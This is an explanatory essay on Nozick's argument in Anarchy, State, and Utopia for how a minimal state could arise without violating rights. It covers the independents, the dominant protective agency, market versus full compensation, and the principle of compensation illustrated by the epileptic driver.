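# Nozick's independents, the dominant protective agency and the principle of compensation

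## The anarchist's challenge and Nozick's answer in outline

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at Harvard. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a government limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. Philosophers have argued mostly about Part II, where Nozick contends that no larger state is just. Part I addresses the more basic question of whether there should be a state at all. Nozick starts from individual rights so strong that it is not obvious any government could respect them, then tries to show how a state could arise from anarchy without violating anyone's rights.

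The trouble in that story comes from a small group of people who pay no one for protection. When somebody wrongs them, they decide for themselves who did it and what punishment fits. Nozick calls them independents. Much of Part I is about what the strongest protection business in a territory may do to them, and what it then owes them.

### Rothbard's charge

Individualist anarchists want private property and free markets but no government. Firms would sell policing and judging, as they now sell insurance. The economist Murray Rothbard was the leading advocate of this view in the later twentieth century. Nozick writes that a long conversation with Rothbard, about six years before the book, stimulated his interest in individualist anarchism.

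The philosopher Eric Mack, in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, sets out Rothbard's two complaints against every state, however small. The main one is about monopoly. An organisation counts as a state only if it controls the use of force across its territory, so it has to suppress or control rival protectors. Nobody objects when those rivals are gangs, but others honestly defend their customers' rights and punish only the guilty. They do just what the state's own officers do, so the state violates their rights by using force on them.

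Rothbard's other objection is that states fund themselves through taxes, which take people's property without their consent. Nozick has the anarchist make a version of this argument: I violate nobody's rights when I decline to buy something for a stranger, so officials who threaten to punish me unless I help pay for that stranger's protection are violating my rights.

Roy Childs had already posed the monopoly complaint as a dilemma in a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who believed in both a minimal state and an absolute ban on starting the use of force (Warren, 2026, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*). Suppose a citizen sets up a service that competes with the government's courts. If the government closes it by force, the government has started the use of force. If the government leaves it alone, the government loses its monopoly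 and becomes one more firm in a market. Rand cancelled Childs's subscription to her newsletter. Warren reads Part I as the detailed reply that Rand and her followers never produced.

### Rights as side constraints

The complaint is a problem for Nozick because he agrees with the anarchists that rights are side constraints. These are limits on how anyone may treat a person, and they hold even when breaking them would bring about more good or fewer violations. Nozick rejects what he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats rights as a goal and aims for a society with as few violations as possible. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, is about to burn down part of a town, and an official could calm it by punishing someone the official knows to be innocent. On Nozick's view, the official may not do so, even though fewer people would then suffer violations.

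The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, which Mack also wrote, gives a starker case. If I can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, who threatens no one, I must not kill the fourth. I would be breaking the constraint myself, even though the murderer will break it three times if I don't.

Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. A person who endures the dentist today benefits later, but a person whom officials sacrifice for the good of the rest gets nothing back, and no larger being called society both suffers the harm and enjoys the gain. Nozick does not claim to have a full theory of where rights come from, and in a footnote he leaves open whether a side constraint would still hold in the face of moral catastrophe. The philosopher Thomas Nagel complained of "libertarianism without foundations". His objection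 is fair for readers who doubt these rights, but it does little to help the anarchist's case, which starts from the same rights.

Because Nozick treats rights as side constraints, he must answer Rothbard by showing that each act on the way to the state wrongs nobody. This is much harder than showing that a state prevents far more violations than it commits, which would be the most natural defence of government. Side constraints rule out that defence, because a government that stopped a thousand robberies by jailing one honest rival would still have wronged the rival.

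### Locke's state of nature

Nozick starts from the state of nature, a condition in which people live without government, as described by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. In Locke's version, a moral law still forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, and everyone may enforce it. Victims and those who act for them may take compensation from the offender, and anyone may punish the offender, as long as the punishment is in proportion to the offence. Self-help enforcement means punishing or collecting compensation oneself, without going through an agency or court.

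Private enforcement of rights works badly, as Locke knew. People who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overrate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly. The other side retaliates, starting a feud that nobody can reliably end, because neither side can be sure the other isn't still aggrieved and waiting for a better moment to strike. Weak people may be unable to enforce their rights against a strong offender. Locke concluded that government is the proper remedy for these "inconveniences".

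Nozick thinks this is too quick. Before anyone calls for a state, he argues, we should see how far people could get by voluntary arrangements. He starts from about the best anarchy anyone could reasonably hope for, in which people mostly, though not always, behave as they ought. Starting from Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all would make the case for government too easy. Nozick holds that a state would be justified if it would arise even from this better anarchy, by steps that are all morally permissible.

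### How one protector comes to dominate

The obvious first arrangement is a pact among neighbours to answer one another's calls for help. But everyone is then permanently on call, and any member, even a paranoid or dishonest one, can summon all the others by claiming to be a victim. Members will also quarrel among themselves. A group that stays out of these quarrels may split into warring factions, so the groups that last will adopt some procedure for finding out who is in the right.

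Specialist entrepreneurs then take over the work, selling different levels of protection at different prices. A client, in Nozick's story, is someone who has bought protection from an agency and transferred to it the right to act on his or her behalf. Agencies will not want clients to go on taking private revenge, because each reprisal may drag the agency into a fight. An agency need not forbid reprisals, since it can refuse to protect a client from the consequences of any it did not approve.

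An agency's moral powers come entirely from its clients. Nozick insists that "no new rights and powers arise" when people band together, so an agency may do only what some individual or combination of individuals could already have done in the state of nature. Its size makes it stronger without giving it more authority, which matters a good deal when it deals with people who are not its clients.

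What happens when clients of different agencies fall out, and their agencies disagree about who is to blame? Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One agency regularly wins the resulting fights, and the loser's clients move over to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters, so clients who live far from theirs move house or change agency.
- The agencies are evenly matched, or foresee that they would be, and agree to send such cases to a third judge or to divide up jurisdiction by rule.

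In all three cases, nearly everybody in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes. Nozick calls the result the dominant protective agency, or association, and he also applies the term to a federation of cooperating agencies.

Ordinary markets do not usually end this way, and Nozick attributes the difference to the product. A second-best car still gets its owner to work, but the value of a protection policy depends on how well it works against the protection other people have bought, so a weaker policy loses value as more people buy the strongest one. Customers gradually move to the leading agency and its rivals shrink, without anyone having to plan it. Nozick compares this to the origin of money, when traders in a barter economy each began accepting whichever goods were easiest to pass on and so settled on a currency without agreeing to have one. He calls this kind of account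 an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith.

Rothbard rejected this argument. *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977, republished by Mises Daily as a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*) argues that protection firms would hardly ever fight, since wars are expensive and frighten customers away. They would agree in advance on arbitrators, of whom there could be thousands. Rothbard counted more than 23,000 professional arbitrators in the United States at the time, with no sign of a local monopoly, and pointed to the medieval fairs of Champagne, where courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business. Nozick calls such a network "one unified federal judicial system", which Rothbard considered a trick of naming, and Childs said that by the same reasoning the world's farmers have a monopoly on food.

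This seriously weakens the prediction that a dominant agency *would* emerge. Mack argues that clients prefer the agency or network that most of their neighbours already use because disputes inside it are cheaper to settle, which is more believable than an account that relies on battles. But even Mack allows that the members of such a federation might compete too much among themselves for it to count as a state. The moral argument needs only the claim that a dominant agency *could* emerge without wronging anyone, because it concerns what an agency may do once it is dominant. That claim is much safer, and Rothbard grants that such an emergence is conceivable.

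### What the dominant agency still lacks

A dominant agency is not yet a state, because it has not forbidden anyone to enforce rights without its permission and it protects only people who pay.

Nozick therefore describes two further stages. An *ultraminimal state* controls all use of force in its territory, apart from immediate self-defence, but protects only its paying clients. A *minimal state* protects everyone. Nozick's finished argument does not rest on taxes, so his initial description of the minimal state as an ultraminimal one that also hands out tax-funded vouchers for protection is misleading. Mack stresses that the state which emerges sells its services like any other business and obliges no one to subscribe. It becomes minimal by extending protection against its own clients to the independents it has restrained.

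A believer in rights can consistently support the ultraminimal state, though it may seem absurd to leave poor or stubborn people without protection. If rights are side constraints, forcing people to pay for someone else's protection violates their rights, while failing to protect them does not. Nozick nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to stop there. He holds that the move from dominant agency to ultraminimal state is permissible, and that the operators then have a moral duty to go on to the minimal state.

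Both moves depend on the independents. Nozick imagines only a few of them, perhaps just one, living among a large population of clients. He suggests that something like this might have happened if settlers had not driven Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the surrounding society. Locke held that nobody may force such people into civil society.

The agency could try to keep independents at a distance. Its clients could ban anyone who will not give up private punishment from entering their land, which would leave the territory full of holes. But this would not stop an independent who can strike from outside or arrive by helicopter. Or the agency could let independents punish whom they like, check afterwards, and act only against those who got it wrong, but by then an independent may have killed an innocent client. So the agency will want to step in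 beforehand, when it does not yet know whether its client is guilty and the independent may be entirely in the right. An independent who has caught the real thief can reasonably reply that the agency should not interfere and that its ignorance is its own problem.

### The argument in seven steps

Nozick's answer runs through two long chapters and many digressions. Stripped down, it goes like this.

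1. In a state of nature, people may enforce their own rights. They may defend themselves, take compensation from those who wrong them, and punish.
2. Clients transfer that power to a protective agency. The agency gets what its clients had and nothing more.
3. One agency, or a federation of agencies, becomes dominant in the territory without violating anyone's rights.
4. Any person may resist others who try to punish him or her by an unreliable or unfair procedure.
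5. So the dominant agency, acting for its clients, may stop independents from using such procedures on them. Because it is the strongest, its own view of which procedures are reliable is the one that prevails, and it becomes an ultraminimal state.
6. This ban makes clients safer at the independents' expense, so the clients must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation.
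7. The cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them against the agency's clients, for a reduced fee where necessary. An agency that does so is a minimal state.

If these steps hold, they answer both of Rothbard's complaints. The agency takes away no right that independents had, because nobody ever had a right to inflict unreliable justice on others. And clients who are charged a little extra so that independents can have cheap protection are paying what they owe for something done on their behalf, rather than being forced to give to the needy.

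Anarchists accept the first two steps of Nozick's argument, and the third is largely a prediction. The moral case depends almost entirely on steps four to six. Warren thinks the argument fails at every stage when read as a claim about what would happen, but accepts that agencies could form and that one could come to dominate. Warren's heaviest criticism is of the treatment of risk and compensation.

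### What a story like this could prove

Rothbard also objected that, as far as anyone can tell, states began in conquest and plunder, and none arose through the process Nozick describes. He concluded that, on Nozick's own terms, the right course would be to abolish every existing state and wait for a better one to emerge by an invisible-hand process.

Nozick anticipates part of this, arguing that an account of how the state could have arisen can help us understand it even if history went otherwise. But such an account does not establish whether an existing government is legitimate, in the sense of having the standing to rule a particular person. Warren distinguishes two claims Nozick may have wanted to establish. The ambitious claim is that a minimal state *would* have arisen if nobody had violated anyone's rights, and that actual governments ought to be cut down to that size to put past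 wrongs right. The philosopher Ralf Bader has defended a reading of this kind. The modest claim is only that a minimal state *could* be justified even though some people under it never agreed to it.

Even the modest claim would be enough to answer anarchists like Rothbard and Childs, who deny that a state can be justified over people who have not consented to acts that would otherwise violate their rights. If everyone consented there would be no puzzle, since consent can permit almost anything. One sound example, even an imaginary one, would refute the anarchists, and the seven steps are supposed to supply it.

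Suppose a *superintelligent protector*, an AI system far more capable than any human institution, protected people's rights and nobody could resist it. Would Nozick's reasoning let it use force on people who declined its protection, and could compensating them make its rule over them legitimate?

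## When a right may be crossed for payment

The dominant agency wants to stop independents from punishing its clients, and it is willing to pay them for the restriction. Before returning to the independents, Nozick spends much of his fourth chapter on the general question of whether payment can ever replace consent when a right is at stake. He pictures a person's rights as a line around an area that others may not simply enter. A boundary crossing is an entry into that area without the person's consent, such as taking their car or breaking their arm.

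Consent removes the problem. On Nozick's view people may let others do anything at all to them, unless they owe it to a third party not to. (Locke disagreed, holding that nobody can license his own killing.) That leaves the crossings nobody agreed to, about which Nozick asks two questions:

1. Why forbid any crossing, instead of allowing it so long as the victim receives compensation?
2. Why not forbid every crossing to which the victim did not consent beforehand?

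Forbidding an act here means punishing people for it as well as making them pay the victim. Letting people cross any right as long as they pay looks unattractive, because a rich person could then do as he liked with everyone else's body and belongings. So does forbidding every crossing the victim hasn't agreed to in advance, since a careful driver whose brakes failed would then deserve punishment.

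### Full compensation

Full compensation is the smallest payment that leaves the victim, judged by their own preferences, no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. The victim would be indifferent between having both the crossing and the payment and having neither.

Nozick admits that he skips several difficulties with this definition. He doesn't settle when to ask the victim, or whether to measure from where she was or from where she was heading if her life was already getting worse. Asking years later would reduce the compensation owed, since people tend to recover with time. He tentatively holds that compensation covers only what a reasonably prudent person would have lost, even if the victim made no effort to limit her losses. Suppose a vandal breaks a shop window, and the shopkeeper, who could have boarded it up for $50, lets the rain ruin $2,000 worth of stock. The vandal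 owes for the window and the boards but not for the stock.

One reason to punish people as well as billing them is that some will pay only if somebody catches them. Let *p* be the chance of capture and *G* the offender's gain. A captured offender pays compensation *C*, goes through the strain of arrest and trial *D*, and covers the cost of the investigation and trial *E*. Nozick points out that these costs are unlikely to deter anyone when

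*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If a theft brings in $1,000, the chance of capture is one in four and capture costs the thief $2,000 in all, the expected gain is $750 and the expected cost is $500. The thief can therefore expect a profit, and deterring the theft may take a further penalty.

But this supports punishing only people who try to avoid paying. Nozick then supposes that compensation is easy to collect. In a note, he imagines a central computer that moves money from the offender's account to the victim's, with no possibility of refusal. The harder problem is why anyone should still have to ask victims first if they could count on being paid like that.

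### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a film company wants to use a woman's orchard for a day. The day is worth up to $1,000 to the company, and the least she would accept for it is $400. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, so they have $600 of gains to divide. If the company uses the orchard without asking and then pays full compensation, she gets $400. If it had asked, the two might have settled on $700. Nozick calls the price that bargaining beforehand would have produced *market compensation*.

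| What the company does | Owner receives | Owner's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Enters without asking, pays full compensation | $400 | $0 | $600 |
| Asks first and agrees on $700 | $700 | $300 | $300 |

The orchard creates the same $600 gain whether or not the company asks, but skipping consent moves the owner's $300 share to the company. A rule that allows any crossing for full compensation therefore has the same effect as requiring every bargain to be struck at the price best for the buyer. Nozick has no theory of the fair price and doubts that anyone else has a good one, but he calls it unfair and arbitrary to give all the gains to the person who crosses the boundary.

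If the company could enter first and pay afterwards, nobody would know how much it should pay. The $700 is an invented figure, and the real price depends on how patient the owner is and how badly the company needs her trees. The best way to find that price is to let them negotiate, and Nozick thinks any other method would be very inaccurate and very cumbersome. So wherever the parties can talk, a duty to pay market compensation becomes in practice a duty to get consent.

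The gap between the two kinds of compensation can shrink. An owner who knows that another company would pay $650 may come to value the day at $650, and then $400 no longer leaves her as well off as before. Nozick raises this point when he asks whether the market price, where a market exists, isn't the least a seller would accept. His argument therefore matters most for things that have no market price, such as an independent's freedom to punish wrongdoers himself.

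Someone might also propose that full compensation is enough when the damage is only a side effect, as when factory smoke drifts over a garden, because the factory isn't using the garden. Nozick replies that a place to dump smoke is also a resource, and people can put a price on it.

### Fear that payment does not remove

Nozick argues that people can fear an injury even when they know they will be compensated for it. In his example, a man slips outside someone's house, breaks his arm, sues and collects $2,000. His neighbour may well think him lucky. But if a stranger tells the neighbour, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises him $2,000 if it happens, Nozick expects the neighbour to spend the month jumping at noises behind him.

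A society that allowed assault for a fee would put many people in the neighbour's position. Most of them would never be attacked, so they would never be paid. An attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injured arm, but he did not cause everyone else's fear, which comes from living under a system that permits such attacks. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated. He contrasts these with private wrongs, where paying the injured party settles the matter. For example, if I knew that someone might take my car next month and pay me fully for the car and the inconvenience, I would not worry about it.

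To avoid alarming others, an attacker might pay his victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet. But people would still know that the system allowed attacks, and without reports they could not even estimate their own chances of being attacked. He might instead announce his plans and compensate everyone the announcement frightened, but hardly anyone could afford that, and people would still worry about announcements they had missed. Nozick admits, however, that such worries may be too weak to justify a ban.

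The case is hardest when the victim comes out ahead. A man hears that his arm may be broken and that, if it is, he will get $500 more than full compensation. He judges the whole package to be good for him, yet he is still afraid. Nozick's explanation is that people can fear part of a package, whatever they think of the whole. The man dreads the moment when his arm breaks, and a larger payment would not change that moment. He cannot be afraid of ending up worse off, because the extra $500 rules that out. Nor is he just afraid that the attacker might go too far, since he would still be afraid if a reliable arm-breaking machine did the job.

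This argument depends on facts about people that could have been different. Nozick concedes that if children brought up among random assaults learned to take them calmly, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid assault. The argument also fails if the duty to pay would by itself deter nearly all attacks. It also seems odd in a book that rejects adding up harms and benefits across people, because it justifies forbidding one person's act by the anxiety that a general permission would cause others. Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, asks whether anyone has a right against fear, and refers readers to the philosopher Hillel Steiner.

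Nozick partly defends himself in a footnote, where he says that an act must already cross somebody's boundary before the question of forbidding it comes up. Breaking an arm violates a right whether or not it frightens the neighbours, and their fear only helps to decide whether payment is an adequate response. That seems right, but fear still gives no reason to require consent for crossings that frighten nobody, such as stealing the car. The case for requiring consent there has to rest on the unfair division of the gains or on some other argument.

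### Using people, and harms beyond repair

Nozick gives his remaining reasons briefly. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate. No sum makes a dead person as well off as before, so a rule that allowed killing for full compensation would in effect allow no killing. Even when an injury can be compensated, the person who causes it may not know in advance whether he can afford the compensation.

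He also objects that a system of paid crossings uses people as means, contrary to the Kantian idea behind side constraints that nobody may use a person for others' purposes without that person's consent. Richer offenders or better insurance could solve the problem of unpaid bills, and a more generous payment could correct the unfair division of gains. But if the wrong lies in deciding for the orchard owner what her orchard is for, paying her $400, $700 or even $5,000 does not undo it.

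Nozick says surprisingly little about how far being used is a wrong in itself. He goes straight on to describe the knowledge that others are using you, and may upset your plans at any time, as "a cost to people", and money can cover costs. His view on the question is hard to tell from the passage, and much of the later dispute about the chapter depends on it.

### When nobody can ask

Despite the many reasons for requiring consent, accidents are one reason not to punish everyone who crosses a boundary without it. If the law punished unintended crossings, even people with the best intentions could not be sure of escaping punishment. Nozick then puts accidents aside and considers people who know that their act will or might cross a boundary. Sometimes they cannot get consent beforehand, either because they have no means of reaching the person the act will affect or because they cannot find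 out who that person is. For example, a crew might be able to save a town from a flood only by digging through the field of a farmer who is away at sea.

In other cases, asking the victim is possible but extremely costly. Nozick's examples include someone who could communicate only after a brain operation and someone who has entered a monastery for six months under a vow of silence. He sees no good reason to draw a sharp line between impossible and very costly, since it is unclear which would describe finding a victim if the search would use up the entire national product of the United States.

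Such acts may go ahead because they do a great deal of good, and their benefits can cover compensation for the damage. Nozick rejects the simpler rule an economist might draw from this, which would allow any crossing that people do not fear whenever asking first would cost even slightly more than settling up afterwards. In his view, saving a few dollars on negotiations does not justify crossing someone's boundary, even if the payment is generous enough to give the victim a share of the gains. The benefits have to be "great enough", and he admits that this phrase helps little without some way of deciding what is enough, and that he leaves the principle unfinished.

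Nozick states clearly, though in a parenthesis, that what prevents consent must be "Some factor other than the victim's refusing to agree." He does not argue for this limit, but the rest of his position would fail without it. If a refusal counted as an obstacle to consent, people would need consent only from those who were willing to give it.

The orchard owner might turn down $900 because she dislikes the film, or because she thinks she can get $999. Either way, the company has found her and she has refused its offer, so it cannot treat her like the farmer at sea. Her refusal may be foolish and may waste $600 of possible gains, but wasted gains alone do not justify a crossing. And if she refuses because no amount of money would make up for having the crew there, the company could not meet even the weaker standard of full compensation.

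### Property rules and liability rules

Lawyers use the terms "property rules" and "liability rules" for the two ways of protecting a right that Nozick compares. The terms come from the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which appeared while a draft of Nozick's Part I was already circulating. Nozick notes that they had independently taken up similar questions.

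Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants what you have must buy it from you at a price you accept. Under a *liability rule*, others can take or destroy it without your agreement if they pay a value set by someone else, even if you would have held out for more. Calabresi and Melamed add a third arrangement, inalienability, under which you may not sell even if you want to. Nozick has little use for it because he thinks people may consent to a great deal.

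Different rules can protect the same thing in different situations. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects Taney's house when his neighbour Marshall wants to buy it. A liability rule applies when the government takes the house for public use and pays for it, and the house is inalienable while Taney is too drunk to know what he is signing.

The usual economic argument for liability rules is close to the one Nozick finds insufficient. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that these rules let a person who values something more than its holder does take it and pay damages, without negotiating first. When bargaining is expensive, this gets the thing to the person who values it most, as a successful bargain would.

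The liability rule is harder to apply in Nozick's setting for two reasons. First, his standard of full compensation depends on the victim's own preferences, while a court applying a liability rule uses an objective value, which may leave an owner who is unusually attached to his property worse off. Second, the person who crosses a boundary and his victim will disagree about what is owed, and a state of nature has no court whose valuation everyone must accept.

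### Mack's charge of inconsistency

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack argues that in chapter 4 Nozick implicitly weakens the rights with which the book begins. On Mack's reading, Nozick presumes there that a right by itself is protected only by a liability rule. If you have a right that I not do something to you, that right requires only that I compensate you for your loss if I do it. You can refuse only when some further fact, such as fear or the difficulty of working out the right payment, makes proper compensation impossible or impractical.

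In chapter 7, where Nozick attacks redistribution, he again treats the power to refuse as central. He describes the core of a property right in X as "the right to determine what shall be done with X". He applies the same idea to people and their work, arguing that whoever takes your earnings takes hours of your life and becomes your part-owner. Mack observes that Nozick never suggests the taking would be permissible if the taker compensated you.

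Mack thinks the weaker view has roots in the book's basic argument. The appeal to people's separate lives rules out imposing losses on one person for another's benefit, but someone who is fully compensated has suffered no net loss. The argument therefore gives her a claim to compensation, but more is needed to show that others must get her consent first. The argument also doesn't rule out forcing people to do what is good for them, which Nozick certainly wanted to rule out.

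The weaker view also has awkward consequences for taxes. If only a liability rule protects your money, an agency could take some of it without asking and repay you in police protection. In Mack's sketch, the agency would justify this by saying that negotiating beforehand is not feasible, because many people would decline to pay, hoping to enjoy safer streets at their neighbours' expense. Yet chapter 7 puts taxing people's earnings on a par with forced labour. Mack recalls in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes that he asked Nozick around 1980 whether he had foreseen anything like this argument, and Nozick said he had not.

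### The best reply

A defender of Nozick can start by denying that chapter 4 adopts the weaker view. Nozick asks there whether payment would be enough, and he spends most of the following pages giving reasons why it usually isn't. One reason is that paid crossings use people as means, which would be a strange objection from someone who thought a right was only a claim to payment. On this reading, your right is a right to choose from the start. In the unusual case where others had no reasonable way to ask for your consent, they owe you payment instead.

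On this reading, the two chapters describe one right in different circumstances, much as different rules protect Taney's house on different days. Chapter 7 is about people whom the tax collector can easily find and ask. But Nozick also allows compensation without consent there. He says that someone who takes an unowned thing, and so leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it, may keep it if he compensates them, whether or not they agree. They never owned the thing, so this is not quite the same as crossing a boundary, but it shows that Nozick had not forgotten about compensation by chapter 7.

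The reply also answers the argument for taxes. People who decline to pay for protection because they hope to get it free are refusing to agree, and a refusal does not count as an obstacle. The agency can hardly claim that it could not reach them, since it intends to bill them.

The reply has limits. Nozick allows a right to be crossed without consent when asking is too expensive, not only when it is impossible, so how secure your right is depends partly on how expensive you are to find. He doesn't say how large the benefits must be, so this problem remains. Mack is also right that Nozick needs a better argument than the separateness of persons for giving people a veto. Even so, the reply is a more convincing account of what chapter 4 says about consent than the charge is.

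If rights include the power to refuse, however, Nozick can't answer Rothbard simply by saying that the dominant agency may cross the independents' boundaries as long as it pays them. The agency knows who the independents are, and they have refused consent. Nozick therefore needs another reason why the agency may restrain them, and he looks for it in the risk that their way of punishing people poses to the innocent.

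## Forbidding risky acts: the principle of compensation

An independent's act of punishment might wrong nobody, so Nozick has to explain when people may use force against an act that is only risky. He develops his answer, the principle of compensation, mostly through cases unrelated to punishment, such as driving a car or running a factory.

### How much risk violates a right?

A right not to be run over does not settle how large a risk of an accident drivers may impose. If imposing any risk violated the right, nobody could drive. If only actual injury violated people's rights, a stranger could put a revolver with one loaded chamber to your head and pull the trigger without wronging you, as long as the gun didn't fire. The line must fall somewhere in between, and Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled way for natural-rights theorists to draw it.

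One idea is to weigh the chance of a harm by its size. Let *p* be the chance that an act harms someone and *H* the size of the harm. The act would then violate that person's rights whenever

*p* × *H* ≥ *V*,

where *V* is a fixed value, the same for all acts. Suppose *V* is $1. A driver with a one in 100,000 chance of doing a pedestrian $50,000 worth of injury imposes an expected harm of 50 cents, which is within the limit. But so is a pickpocket who is certain to get away with 50 cents. In the tradition Nozick works in, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so *V* can be no higher than the value of a pin. If *V* is a penny, the same driver is fifty times over the limit, and hardly anyone could take a car out.

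The formula fails because the tradition has no smallest wrong against which to measure risks. In a footnote, Nozick suggests that a theory might sort risky acts by something other than their probability, and so forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He adds that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory theory of that kind.

Small risks also add up. You might not worry about a single act that is very unlikely to hurt you, yet reasonably fear ten thousand such acts by ten thousand different people. No single person is responsible for your fear, since you would be about as afraid if any one of them stopped. Banning all the acts would be stricter than necessary, because some could go on safely. A government could tax them or choose among them. It might allow railways and mines because they are valuable, but forbid compulsory Russian roulette even if the gun had so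 many chambers that the risk to a passer-by was no greater than from a train. In a state of nature nobody is entitled to make that choice. Nozick thinks an invisible-hand process might keep the total risk down, but admits that nobody has described one.

### Three responses to a risky act

Since no theory has drawn the line, Nozick lists what people in a state of nature might do about any particular risky act:

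1. They forbid it and punish whoever does it, even if he pays compensation or turns out to have crossed no boundary.
2. They allow it, provided he compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. They allow it, provided he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not the harm comes about.

Suppose blasting at a quarry gives each of 500 nearby houses a one in 500 chance of $20,000 in damage. If the quarry pays only for actual damage, it will on average pay one owner $20,000. If it pays for the risk, it will pay every owner about $40, plus something for any fear. People can turn either arrangement into the other. Owners who receive $40 each can pool the money to cover whoever suffers the damage, and owners who would receive $20,000 if their house were damaged can sell that claim beforehand for up to $40.

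Nozick thinks that paying everyone at risk is the fairest arrangement, but measuring every risk and paying for it would be enormously expensive. The legal scholar Charles Fried had suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people let one another impose "normal" risks of death without payment because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return for granting it to the others. Nozick replies that this is unfair to children who die. A child killed by a car has borne other people's risks without getting the chance to impose any, and it hardly helps that the children who survive will get that chance.

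Death is also the hardest harm to compensate afterwards. While alive, a person might sell the right to any payment his estate would receive if someone killed him. That would not fully compensate those who died, but Nozick thinks everyone might accept this arrangement in advance as reasonably satisfactory.

### The epileptic driver

Some people have neither the savings nor the insurance to pay for the damage they might do. Forbidding them to act may punish someone who harmed no one. Almost everything people do raises somebody's risk a little, so a society that banned every risky act by people who couldn't pay for the damage would not be very free. But if others let them act, any victims bear the losses themselves.

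Nozick's main example is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. A seizure at the wheel could kill someone, but any given driver with epilepsy might never have an accident, in which case forbidding him to drive prevents nothing. Other people forbid it because they can't tell in advance which of these drivers will turn out harmless, and Nozick asks why such a driver should bear "the full burden of our inability". In a society built around cars, he will have to hire a chauffeur or take taxis. It seems fair that the people whom the ban makes safer should help pay for this.

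But they can't owe compensation to everyone they stop from taking risks. If a man plays Russian roulette on me, I may stop him in self-defence and owe him nothing. If a factory's neighbours forbid an efficient but very dangerous process, they don't have to make up the owner's lost profits. Nozick needs a principle that requires compensation for the driver but not for the gunman or the factory owner.

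Nozick's digression on pollution in the same pages makes the driver's claim to compensation look stranger. He thinks the fairest arrangement for noisy aeroplanes is for airlines, and ultimately their passengers, to pay the people who live near the airport. With the epileptic driver, the people in danger pay the person who endangers them. In both cases those who gain from the arrangement pay those it disadvantages, but the driver's neighbours gain only safety from something he might have done to them.

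### Disadvantage

Nozick first tries to separate the cases by the kind of act. He suggests that people may deserve compensation when an act is common and important in life, and others forbid them to do it because they do it more dangerously than most. This would cover driving but not playing Russian roulette on strangers. But any act can be described in many ways. The roulette player can describe his act as having fun, which other people are allowed to do, and the factory owner can describe his as earning a living.

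So Nozick considers the position the ban leaves the person in, rather than the act itself. In his sense, someone suffers a *disadvantage* when a ban leaves him worse off than people in his society normally are. Being worse off than he would have been without the ban is not enough. If a ban cuts a factory owner's annual profits from $200,000 to $120,000, he still has a good living, and nobody else has a right to use the most profitable method regardless of danger.

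| Person restrained | What the ban takes away | Position after the ban | What the others owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epileptic driver | Driving, in a society that depends on cars | Worse than normal | Compensation for the disadvantage, such as taxi fares |
| Russian roulette player | One way of having fun | Normal | Nothing |
| Factory owner with other options | The most profitable process | Normal | Nothing |
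| Factory owner with no other way to earn a living | A livelihood | Worse than normal | Perhaps compensation |

Nozick says that even a roulette player might have a claim to compensation if his gun had 100,000 chambers and he could enjoy nothing else in life, though Nozick calls this an extravagant supposition.

Under the *principle of compensation*, when people try to make themselves safer by forbidding acts that "only might harm others", they must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages for the disadvantages it causes. If the epileptic driver must now pay for taxis and also misses his Sunday drives, his neighbours clearly owe him something for the taxis. Whether they owe him anything for the Sunday drives depends on whether missing them leaves him in a worse position than normal or merely less happy than he was.

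Nozick has no theory of disadvantage that would settle such questions. He says one might use such a theory "if one had it", but the lack of one matters more than his tone suggests. Full compensation depends on the victim's own preferences, while disadvantage depends on what is normal around him. The same epileptic would have a much weaker claim in a city with good trains. If home-made rockets were banned, a man who cares for little except launching them could lose most of what he values and receive nothing, because most people live well without them.

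The principle is also unclear when a ban changes what is normal. If a town forbids only epileptics to drive, they are worse placed than their neighbours, but if it forbids everyone to drive, nobody is worse placed than anyone else, and the town might seem to owe nothing. It would be odd if people could avoid owing compensation by widening a ban. Measuring each person's position against what was normal before the ban would prevent this, but that is an addition to Nozick's principle.

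Nozick admits that he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out. He jokes that supporters of a rival principle would resent this if they knew how much harder he will be on theirs in the next chapter. He argues that, for a beginning, it is enough to ask whether "something like it will do". That is fair as long as he is claiming only that the people restrained must get some compensation, but the vagueness becomes harder to excuse once someone has to say how much the agency owes an independent.

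### A limit on bans

The principle is supposed to discourage bans that do more harm than good. If the extra safety is worth less to the people who want a ban than the disadvantage the ban would cause, they will be unable or unwilling to pay the compensation, so they will not impose the ban. Nozick thinks this is the right result.

Suppose 1,000 neighbours would each pay up to $5 a year to keep the epileptic driver off the road, and the disadvantage to him is $3,000 a year in taxi fares. They can pay him $3 each and still be better off. If each would pay only up to $2, they could not raise the money, and he would go on driving.

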